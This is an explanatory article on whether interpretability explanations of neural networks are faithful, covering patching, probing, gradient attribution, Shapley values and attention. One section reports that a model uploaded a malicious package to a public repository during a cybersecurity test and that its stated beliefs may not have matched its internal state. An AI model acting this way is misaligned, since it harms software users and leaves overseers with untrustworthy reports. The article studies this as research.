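# Are interpretability explanations faithful? What attribution, patching and probing show about a model

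## What does it mean for an explanation of a model to be faithful?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the method the finished model will use to solve a given problem, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards.

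An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes, regardless of how convincing it seems to a person. An unfaithful explanation can be hard to notice because it may be clear and sensible, and may match how a person would have handled the same problem. Much of the research on faithfulness concerns language models, which predict how a text continues.

### Inside a transformer

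Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has twelve layers.

In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every part of a layer takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer L is therefore a plain sum:

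vector after layer L = starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

The terms in this sum are not independent, because a later part of the transformer computes its output from everything that earlier parts added. Removing one term therefore changes others, which makes it harder to explain the transformer part by part by measuring each term's contribution.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result. The entries in the longer list are the block's neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components,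 which are parts of the network that researchers can study separately. An activation is any value or vector that the network computes while processing an input.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the gap between two logits determines the odds between their tokens. A gap of 4 makes one token about 55 times as probable as the other.

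Much of the literature studies how models complete one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, count it among the most studied tasks in the field. It is useful for this research because even small models can do it. In the *MIB* tests, GPT-2 Small got 92% of such sentences right but failed almost completely at arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

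The usual measure of behaviour on this task is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Subtracting is useful because much of what the model computes has nothing to do with choosing between the two names. For example, a component that only makes a name more likely than a verb raises both scores, so its effect cancels.

A gradient measures how sensitive the logit difference is to some number inside the network. If the gradient for one activation is 0.2, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.002. One backward pass gives the gradients for every activation, so computing them takes little compute. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Raising the same activation by 10 might raise the logit difference by 2, leave it unchanged, or lower it.

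### The kinds of evidence

Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the store sentence, the resulting heat map might be darkest over the second "John".

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the model's activations, such as which of the two people is the giver. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) caution in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes.

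In activation patching, researchers run the model twice, replace an activation in one run with its value from the other, and measure how the output changes. The second run normally uses a counterfactual input, which is a minimally changed sentence that calls for a different answer. For example, in a sentence that first mentions John and Mary, changing the ending from "John gave an apple to" to "Mary gave an apple to" changes the correct next word from "Mary" to "John".

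A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The standard check is to ablate everything else and see whether the model still produces the behaviour. Ablating means replacing the other contributions with zero, an average or their values on another input.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature, that researchers hope stands for one concept.

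### Faithful and plausible

Suppose someone explains the answer "Mary" by saying that the model works out that John is the giver and infers that the apple must go to the other person. A reader would justify the answer this way, but the model might instead suppress whichever name has already occurred twice, or favour the name that came first. All of these procedures produce "Mary" on the store sentence, so we can't tell from the output which one the model used.

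Most later work distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many papers conflated the two or didn't say which one they were measuring. To illustrate the danger, they described a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation states the model's real reasons, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Lyu and colleagues point to experiments on predicting reoffending, college acceptance and credit in which the model relied on race or gender and a misleading explanation hid this from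 users.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being even roughly true. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imagined system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight would misrepresent what drove the prediction.

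Asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness also fails, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Grading explanations against the correct answers to the task does not work either, because an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes, and such a test favours accounts of what the model should have done.

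Barez and colleagues criticise the field because researchers still tend to demonstrate that their results are understandable and pay less attention to whether they are faithful. This habit rewards persuasive explanations, and the problem is worse with the newest tools because their output is fluent English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, but the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the team checked its case studies with independent methods. The same caution applies to older tools, because attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can all yield plausible-looking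 explanations of networks with random weights (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).

### Checking without an answer key

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the true mechanism to compare an explanation with. Researchers can get around this by building a model that uses a mechanism they chose, as Mueller and colleagues did for the indirect object task. It is reassuring when an explanation method recovers that mechanism, but the same method may not work on a model that learned its mechanism through ordinary training.

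For ordinary models, the tests have to be indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed them in 2020 and found that each relied on an assumption about how reasoning shows in behaviour. Some tests assume that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This assumption can fail for sentences like the one about the store. The giver is also the repeated name in every sentence of that pattern, so a model that tracks givers and a model that suppresses repeated names would agree on the entire dataset despite reasoning differently.

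Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs on similar inputs, so they penalize a method if its explanations change a lot while the output stays the same. These tests can expose a bad method, but they can hardly confirm that a method is good, because that would require checking an enormous number of cases, perhaps every possible input.

Heat-maps also rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. If it holds, we can test a heat-map by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes, or by deleting the lowest-scoring words and checking whether it stays the same. The assumption is doubtful for the store sentence, where the second "John" matters because the name has already appeared once.

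Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that because an explanation is simpler than the model, it loses information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. Showing that a method is unfaithful somewhere is therefore easy and not very informative. They asked for graded measures instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so that researchers could say whether a method is faithful enough for a certain task or region of inputs. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues found no consensus on how to quantify faithfulness. They noted that authors typically use one evaluation method, so results from different studies are often incompatible. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still calling for standard protocols.

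### Faithfulness as a number

Researchers who study circuits do have a graded measure, and confusingly they also call it faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio. Let m be the logit difference. Then

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

where m(circuit) is the logit difference that remains when researchers ablate every component outside the circuit. Say the full model has a logit difference of 4, the model with everything ablated has 0.5, and the circuit alone has 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between a model with nothing working and the model as it is. An f of 0 would mean that it recovers none of the gap, and an f of 1 that it matches the full model's logit difference. In terms of odds the shortfall looks larger: the full model prefers "Mary" by about 55 to 1, the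 circuit by about 27 to 1.

The ratio can also exceed 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out may reach a logit difference of, say, 4.7, which gives f = 1.2. That circuit is useful for finding the parts that help the model do the task, but it is incomplete as a description of the model's whole procedure. Mueller and colleagues observe that papers have used "faithfulness" for both aims, often with ad hoc definitions, so they split the measure into two benchmark scores.

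The value of f also depends on choices the experimenter makes. If all the replacement activations come from the sentence in which Mary does the giving, the fully ablated model produces the output for that sentence, and its logit difference might be −4 instead of 0.5. Even if the circuit's score stayed at 3.3, f would then be 7.3 / 8, or 0.91. Mueller and colleagues note that the counterfactual also affects which task is being tested. If one of the names is replaced with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

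So a high f is one test of faithfulness in the broad sense, but it can't define it. The full model scores exactly 1 as a circuit of itself and explains nothing, so a score means little without the circuit's size. When m is an average over many sentences, a circuit can reach 3.3 by scoring 6 on half of them and 0.6 on the rest, even though the full model scores 4 on each. f also only tests which parts were chosen. Someone who proposes a circuit usually also describes what each head in it does, and that description could be entirely wrong without changing f.

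### Investigations of misbehaving models

For years these questions mattered mostly to specialists, but they now affect how companies explain their systems' behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks completely towards work of more immediate use for safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is the growing number of investigations into misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. These investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking", as Lindsey puts it, when it acted.

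One such investigation concerned Claude Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted those statements, but in September 2026 it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs on that basis alone. Its later assessment drew on several kinds of evidence. When investigators reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of its activations "weakly suggested" that its statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected.

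A model that is mistaken about its surroundings needs a different fix from one whose stated beliefs do not match its internal state. An unfaithful reading of the activations could lead developers to choose the wrong fix.

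## Why can three methods give three answers about the same model?

Attribution, patching and probing can seem to give conflicting results about the same model, even when researchers apply each method correctly. The methods measure different quantities, whose values can differ for the same component. A network with three hidden units is enough to show this.

### A network small enough to check by hand

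The input x is either 0 or 1. Three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, each copy x, and the output is

y = min(1, h1 + h2)

So y is 0 when x is 0, and 1 when x is 1. Either h1 or h2 alone can raise the output to its ceiling of 1, and h3 has no effect on it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with the same kind of ceiling to show how attribution methods can miss inputs that matter.

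Each unit always equals x, so a probe trained on any one of them recovers x with 100% accuracy. That includes h3, even though deleting h3 would never change the output.

Next, we apply activation patching. In the x = 1 run, all three units are 1. If we replace h1 with its value from the x = 0 run, the output is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so h1 seems not to matter. But if we insert h1 = 1 into the x = 0 run, the output rises from 0 to 1, so h1 seems to control it completely. Replacing both h1 and h2 in the x = 1 run with their x = 0 values lowers the output to 0.

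The gradient also depends on the run. At x = 1 the sum h1 + h2 is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in h1 has no effect and its gradient is 0. At x = 0 the sum is below the ceiling and the gradient is 1.

Some attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, average the gradient along a path between two inputs. If all three units move together from 0 to 1, h1 + h2 reaches the ceiling halfway. The gradient for h1 is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for h2, and it is 0 for h3. The three scores add up to 1, which is the whole change in the output.

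| Measurement | h1 | h2 | h3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | Can we read x from this unit? |
| Fall in output when we replace the unit in the x = 1 run | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the output need this unit while the others stay at 1? |
| Rise in output when we insert the unit's value into the x = 0 run | 1 | 1 | 0 | Can this unit produce the output while the others stay at 0? |
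| Gradient at x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would a tiny change in this unit matter at x = 1? |
| Gradient at x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Would a tiny change in this unit matter at x = 0? |
| Gradient averaged between the runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | What share of the total change in output do we credit to this unit? |
| Fall in output when we replace h1 and h2 together in the x = 1 run | 1 (for the pair) | 1 (for the pair) | not replaced | Does the output need at least one of the pair? |

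Every number in the table is correct, but some are easy to misinterpret. When we replace one unit at a time in the x = 1 run, h1 and h3 both score 0, although the output depends on h1 but not on h3. The gradient at x = 1 is also 0 for both units. Someone who ran only these two tests might take their agreement as confirmation that the network doesn't use h1.

Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Experiments that change one cause at a time can then miss all of them (Mueller, 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*).

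### Removing a value and inserting it

Replacing h1 in the x = 1 run and inserting its value from that run into the x = 0 run are both activation patching, but they gave opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric. In their terms, noising removes a value from the normal run to test whether a component is necessary, while denoising inserts that value into the counterfactual run to test whether the component is sufficient.

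The toy network is an OR gate because either h1 or h2 is enough. If the output were min(h1, h2), the network would be an AND gate. Removing h1 from the x = 1 run (noising) would then lower the output to 0, while inserting it into the x = 0 run (denoising) would do nothing. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the two.

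Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two results differ:

effect of removal = effect of insertion + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. It equals the output of the normal run, minus the output after insertion, minus the output after removal, plus the output of the counterfactual run. For h1 this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The equation is then 0 = 1 − 1, because h1 has an effect of 1 on its own but no effect when h2 is already doing the same job.

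The interaction can be large in real language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. On a subject-verb agreement task, the counterfactual input changed one word between singular and plural. The rank correlation was 0.996, so the choice of direction hardly mattered. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used new names and repeated none of them. On a task about completing years, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

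One head in GPT-2 Small, a "name mover" that copies a name to the output, behaves much like h1. Inserting its activation raised the logit difference by 2.58 on average, the most of any of the model's 144 heads. Removing the activation lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which would rank the head twelfth in importance.

Comparing the two directions shows that h1's effect depends on something else in the network, but doesn't identify it. To identify it, we have to replace units together. Replacing h1 and h3 in the x = 1 run leaves the output at 1, while replacing h1 and h2 lowers it to 0, so h1's effect depends on h2. This kind of search soon takes a lot of compute, because a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more.

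Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. Patching one head at a time generally can't show whether that effect would be the same after an earlier head changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the pair was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both together.

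An interaction between heads that is hard to detect may be too small to matter. Kadu and colleagues tested one well-known connection in GPT-2 Small, between a head that helps suppress the repeated name and a later name mover head. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that some measurements of a single head still hold when another head changes.

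### Estimands and the three levels of causal questions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a general account of these disagreements in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They borrow the term estimand from statistics, where it means the precise quantity a method targets. Each row of the table above has a different estimand.

Researchers often use a method to support a claim about something it doesn't measure. A probe measures how well we can read a property from the activations, but researchers may cite its accuracy as evidence that the model represents the property. Activation patching measures how the output changes after a particular replacement, but researchers may conclude that they have found the only component responsible. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, though people often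 want to know which parts of the input were responsible for the output.

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

- Association: does A occur together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. In the toy network, h3 predicts the output perfectly because x determines both. This is an association, and intervening on h3 does not change the output.

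Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, where a model declines to help with a harmful request. At the level of association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused, then test whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, the researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as whether the prompt mentions weapons, that affects both these activations and the decision to refuse.

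To get interventional evidence, researchers replace the layer's activations with a chosen value, run the rest of the model, and compare the refusal rate with the usual rate. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might produce refusals too. The same intervention also might not work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

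The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. An answer supports a claim about that run only. To extend that claim to other prompts, researchers would need a structural model, a description of which variables affect which others and how.

### What stays fixed in a counterfactual?

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Joshi and colleagues apply them to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". The first step, abduction, is to infer from the observed run which background conditions produced it. The second, action, is to set layer 5 to the new activations. The third, prediction, is to work out the result with the background conditions held fixed.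 In their view, activation patching carries out only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional.

One could object that neural networks are unusually easy to study this way. Mueller describes them as complete causal graphs, because their computations fully determine how an input becomes an output. A researcher can record every activation in a run, change one and calculate exactly what follows, which nobody can do with a patient in a medical trial.

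This is a strong objection, but full access to the network doesn't tell us what to hold fixed. Suppose we ask whether the toy network's output would still have been 1 if h1 had been 0. If h2 stays at 1, it would. But h1 is normally 0 only when x is 0, and then h2 is 0 too, so the output would not be 1. Ordinary patching holds h2 fixed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) instead changes the input and lets the new values pass through the unchanged network, which would give the second answer.

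Attribution's place among the levels can also be disputed. Joshi and colleagues classify its evidence as associational because nobody intervenes on the process that generates the data. This seems too strict for a gradient inside a network. At x = 0, the gradient for h1 correctly predicts that raising h1 by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.01, and raising h1 is a very small intervention.

The distinction between levels is still useful for checking how researchers word their results. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supported. The gap was two levels for 23 claims, as when researchers report a successful probe by saying that the model "encodes" a property.

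These figures are rough. The share falls to 47% without the claims that counted only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and the language models' classifications of the wording agreed only moderately. Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the property. Joshi and colleagues say their study measures the risk of misreading and should not be cited as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

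### Different questions

Two methods may disagree because they estimate different quantities. This can happen even within one family of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements among attribution methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference, which is the starting point against which a method measures each contribution.

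In the toy network, averaging the gradient from a reference of 0 gave h1 a score of 0.5. Another reasonable reference is 0.5, the average of each unit's two values. The sum h1 + h2 then starts at 1, already at the ceiling, so the gradient is 0 all the way to x = 1 and h1 scores 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two such scores is correct. The first score divides up a change in output from 0 to 1, but with the second reference the output is 1 from the start, so there is no change to divide.

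The circuit a search finds also depends on the outcome it is meant to explain. Mueller re-examined a circuit that helps Pythia-70M, a small research model, continue numbered lists. The circuit contained an SAE feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the same method and model, but changed the outcome from the difference between two possible next tokens to the feature's activation, which is an intermediate step. This search traced the feature back to others that detect particular numbers and increasing sequences.

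### Estimation error

Methods that estimate the same quantity can also disagree because at least one of them is inaccurate. For example, the exact path average for h1 is 0.5, but sampling the gradient only at the start of the path, a third of the way along and two-thirds of the way along gives 1, 1 and 0, which average to 0.67. Taking more samples would reduce this error.

Using a gradient to predict the result of a large change is riskier. At x = 0, the gradients for h1 and h2 are both 1, so they predict that inserting both units would raise the output by 2, but the ceiling limits the rise to 1. At x = 1, the gradients predict that removing both units would have no effect, but removing them lowers the output to 0.

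Researchers accept this kind of error when they use attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would show, because it is much faster. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two on models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely matched the exact effects, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, attribution patching estimated that changing directions in the instructions had the largest positive effect of any type of change, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Both methods target the same quantity, so the exact result shows that the estimate was wrong, but researchers can't check one method against another in this way when the two measure different quantities.

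### Interventions that alter the mechanism

An experiment may also change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching an activation can change how the rest of the network processes it, so the result may depend on where the replacement came from or how strongly the researchers applied it. Later components may also make up for an ablated one, an effect called self-repair.

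Another danger is that the patched activation may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything that occurs when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's normal activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. But taking the first number from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports measurements of such shifts in practice for three popular kinds of intervention.

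The shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't, because the output may then change as predicted but for a different reason.

Even the simplest swap in the toy network creates an abnormal state, since h1 and h2 are always equal in normal runs. To see why this could matter, add one term to the output:

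y = min(1, h1 + h2) − |h1 − h2|

The new term is 0 on both possible inputs, so the network's outputs are the same as before. But replacing h1 in the x = 1 run now lowers the output from 1 to 0, and inserting h1 = 1 into the x = 0 run leaves the output at 0. The new term has reversed both patching results, so the OR gate now looks like an AND gate.

If we changed x instead of h1, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* does, h1 and h2 would stay equal, so this term would stay inactive. But h3 would change too, so the experiment couldn't show that the output ignores h3.

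## Do importance scores for parts of the input show what the model relied on?

Input attribution methods can give the same word different scores, even in a five-word sentence, because each method measures a word's contribution to the output differently.

Suppose a model rates how positive the review "The film was not bad" is. Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let b do the same for "bad", and let the rating be

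F = 3nb − 2b

The other three words have no effect. "Bad" alone gives −2, "not" alone gives 0, and the two together give 1, so the model treats "not bad" as mild praise. In a real language model, each word is represented by a vector, and the methods below score the word by adding up the scores of the vector's entries.

### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a feature contributes its value multiplied by its coefficient. Gradient times input extends this to a network by using the gradient in place of the coefficient. When both words are present, the gradient is 3b = 3 for n ("not") and 3n − 2 = 1 for b ("bad"). Both inputs are 1, so "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 1.

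In this example, each word's score equals the amount the rating would fall if we deleted only that word. But the scores add up to 4, while the rating is only 1. The method can also give a score of 0 to a word that matters, as the gradient did for h1 at the toy network's ceiling.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to avoid the ceiling problem. The score for input i is

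(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where x is the actual input and x′ is the reference, which they call the baseline and which stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word. No word has that vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

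In the review, n and b share a value, α, that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for n is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for b is 3α − 2, which averages −0.5. So "not" scores 1.5 and "bad" scores −0.5. As in the toy network, the scores add up to the whole change in output, which is 1 here. This property is called completeness. In practice, researchers approximate the average with 20 to 300 points along the line, and they can check that they used enough by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

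"Bad" now has a score of −0.5, although deleting it would lower the rating from 1 to 0. Both numbers are correct, because "bad" lowers the rating when "not" is absent and raises it when "not" is present, and integrated gradients averages over the states in between. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that the review would have scored higher without "bad".

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms. Among methods that average gradients along a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Sarpong and Commey note that such proofs cover only a class of methods chosen in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is the right choice overall.

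One of the axioms requires that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. This is reasonable for dividing credit among inputs, but it means the scores can't distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function. At best, the scores show which inputs the output depends on, not how the model uses them.

Importance scores can still be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" scored highly for numeric answers, as it should, but the name "charles" scored highly for a yes-or-no answer. A developer who saw this could test whether the network had learned a false association between the name and yes-or-no questions.

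### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to models under the name SHAP. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words.

If "not" arrives before "bad", the rating stays at 0. If it arrives after "bad", the rating rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3. The average is 1.5. "Bad" changes the rating by −2 when it comes first and by 1 when it comes second, which averages −0.5. For M words, the general formula is

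score for i = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [F(S and i) − F(S)]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before i. Five words have 32 subsets, but 20 words have more than a million, so researchers usually work from a sample.

Shapley values match integrated gradients here, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values. Whichever input is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half. They concede that preferring one answer over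 the other is "somewhat subjective".

The two methods also define a missing word differently. SHAP averages the model's output over the words that could have been there, given the other words. That average is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to draw replacements from other examples as if words were independent. "The film was not bad" might then become "The film was very bad", or something ungrammatical.

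### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Attention weights require no extra calculation, because the model already computes them. Suppose an attention head at the last word of the review gives raw scores of 0 to "The", "film" and "was", 1 to "not" and 2 to "bad". The model exponentiates these scores and divides each by the total, which gives "bad" a weight of 0.56, "not" 0.21 and the others 0.08 each. The head then adds up information from the five positions in those proportions.

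Attention weights can't simply be read as importance scores. They are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer. A heavily weighted position may also supply a vector that later layers ignore. And by the second layer, the position of "bad" may already contain information about "not". Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection about an older kind of network, in which words could also affect the output through a memory that bypassed attention.

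*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found little correlation between attention weights, gradients and the effect of leaving out one word at a time, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023). Jain and Wallace also replaced a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and found that the prediction often barely changed.

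Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model's attention weights come from the same training as the rest of the network, so changing them by hand for one input doesn't show that a trained model could have worked that way. A fairer test would train a whole model to use different attention weights. They also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false.

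The low correlations are weak evidence against attention, because they count against it only if the other scores are faithful, an assumption that Jain and Wallace acknowledged. Two correctly computed scores can easily disagree, as gradient times input and integrated gradients do about the sign of "bad" in a model we can check by hand. A stronger argument against treating attention weights as importance scores is that they measure only how much a head takes from each position, while the effect on the output also depends on what the head takes and what later layers do with it.

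### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each saliency method's heat maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them with over 95% accuracy, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

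Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird in the picture was still recognisable in the heat map. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the picture remains visible in the heat map regardless of the gradient. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for an explanation of a working model.

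The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its map highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and looked different for one with random weights. A method that fails on some images may therefore be informative on others. Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, so the explanation can still be inaccurate.

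### Deleting the words that score highest

Deletion tests check the scores against the model's behaviour. *ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2020), a benchmark for models that give reasons, popularised two of them for text. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when we delete the words an explanation selects. Sufficiency is how much it falls when we keep only those words. A good explanation should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second.

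The review shows why both measures are necessary. Deleting "not" lowers the rating by 3, but deleting both "not" and "bad" lowers it by only 1, so an explanation that selects only "not" scores better on comprehensiveness than one that selects both words. The complete explanation scores better on sufficiency, because "not bad" alone keeps the full rating of 1 while "not" alone gives 0.

The main difficulty is that deleting words makes a text off-distribution. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the gaps themselves may have caused the drop. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on classification tasks in the usual way and then masked every word. With no words to use, the best possible strategy was to guess the most common answer every time, and the model did worse than that.

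Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the problem in images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with a constant colour. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the pictures, and most of the original drop came from the altered pictures being unlike the ones the first classifier was trained on.

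### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods with ROAR (remove and retrain). For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and test images, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90%, then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the method had done at finding informative pixels.

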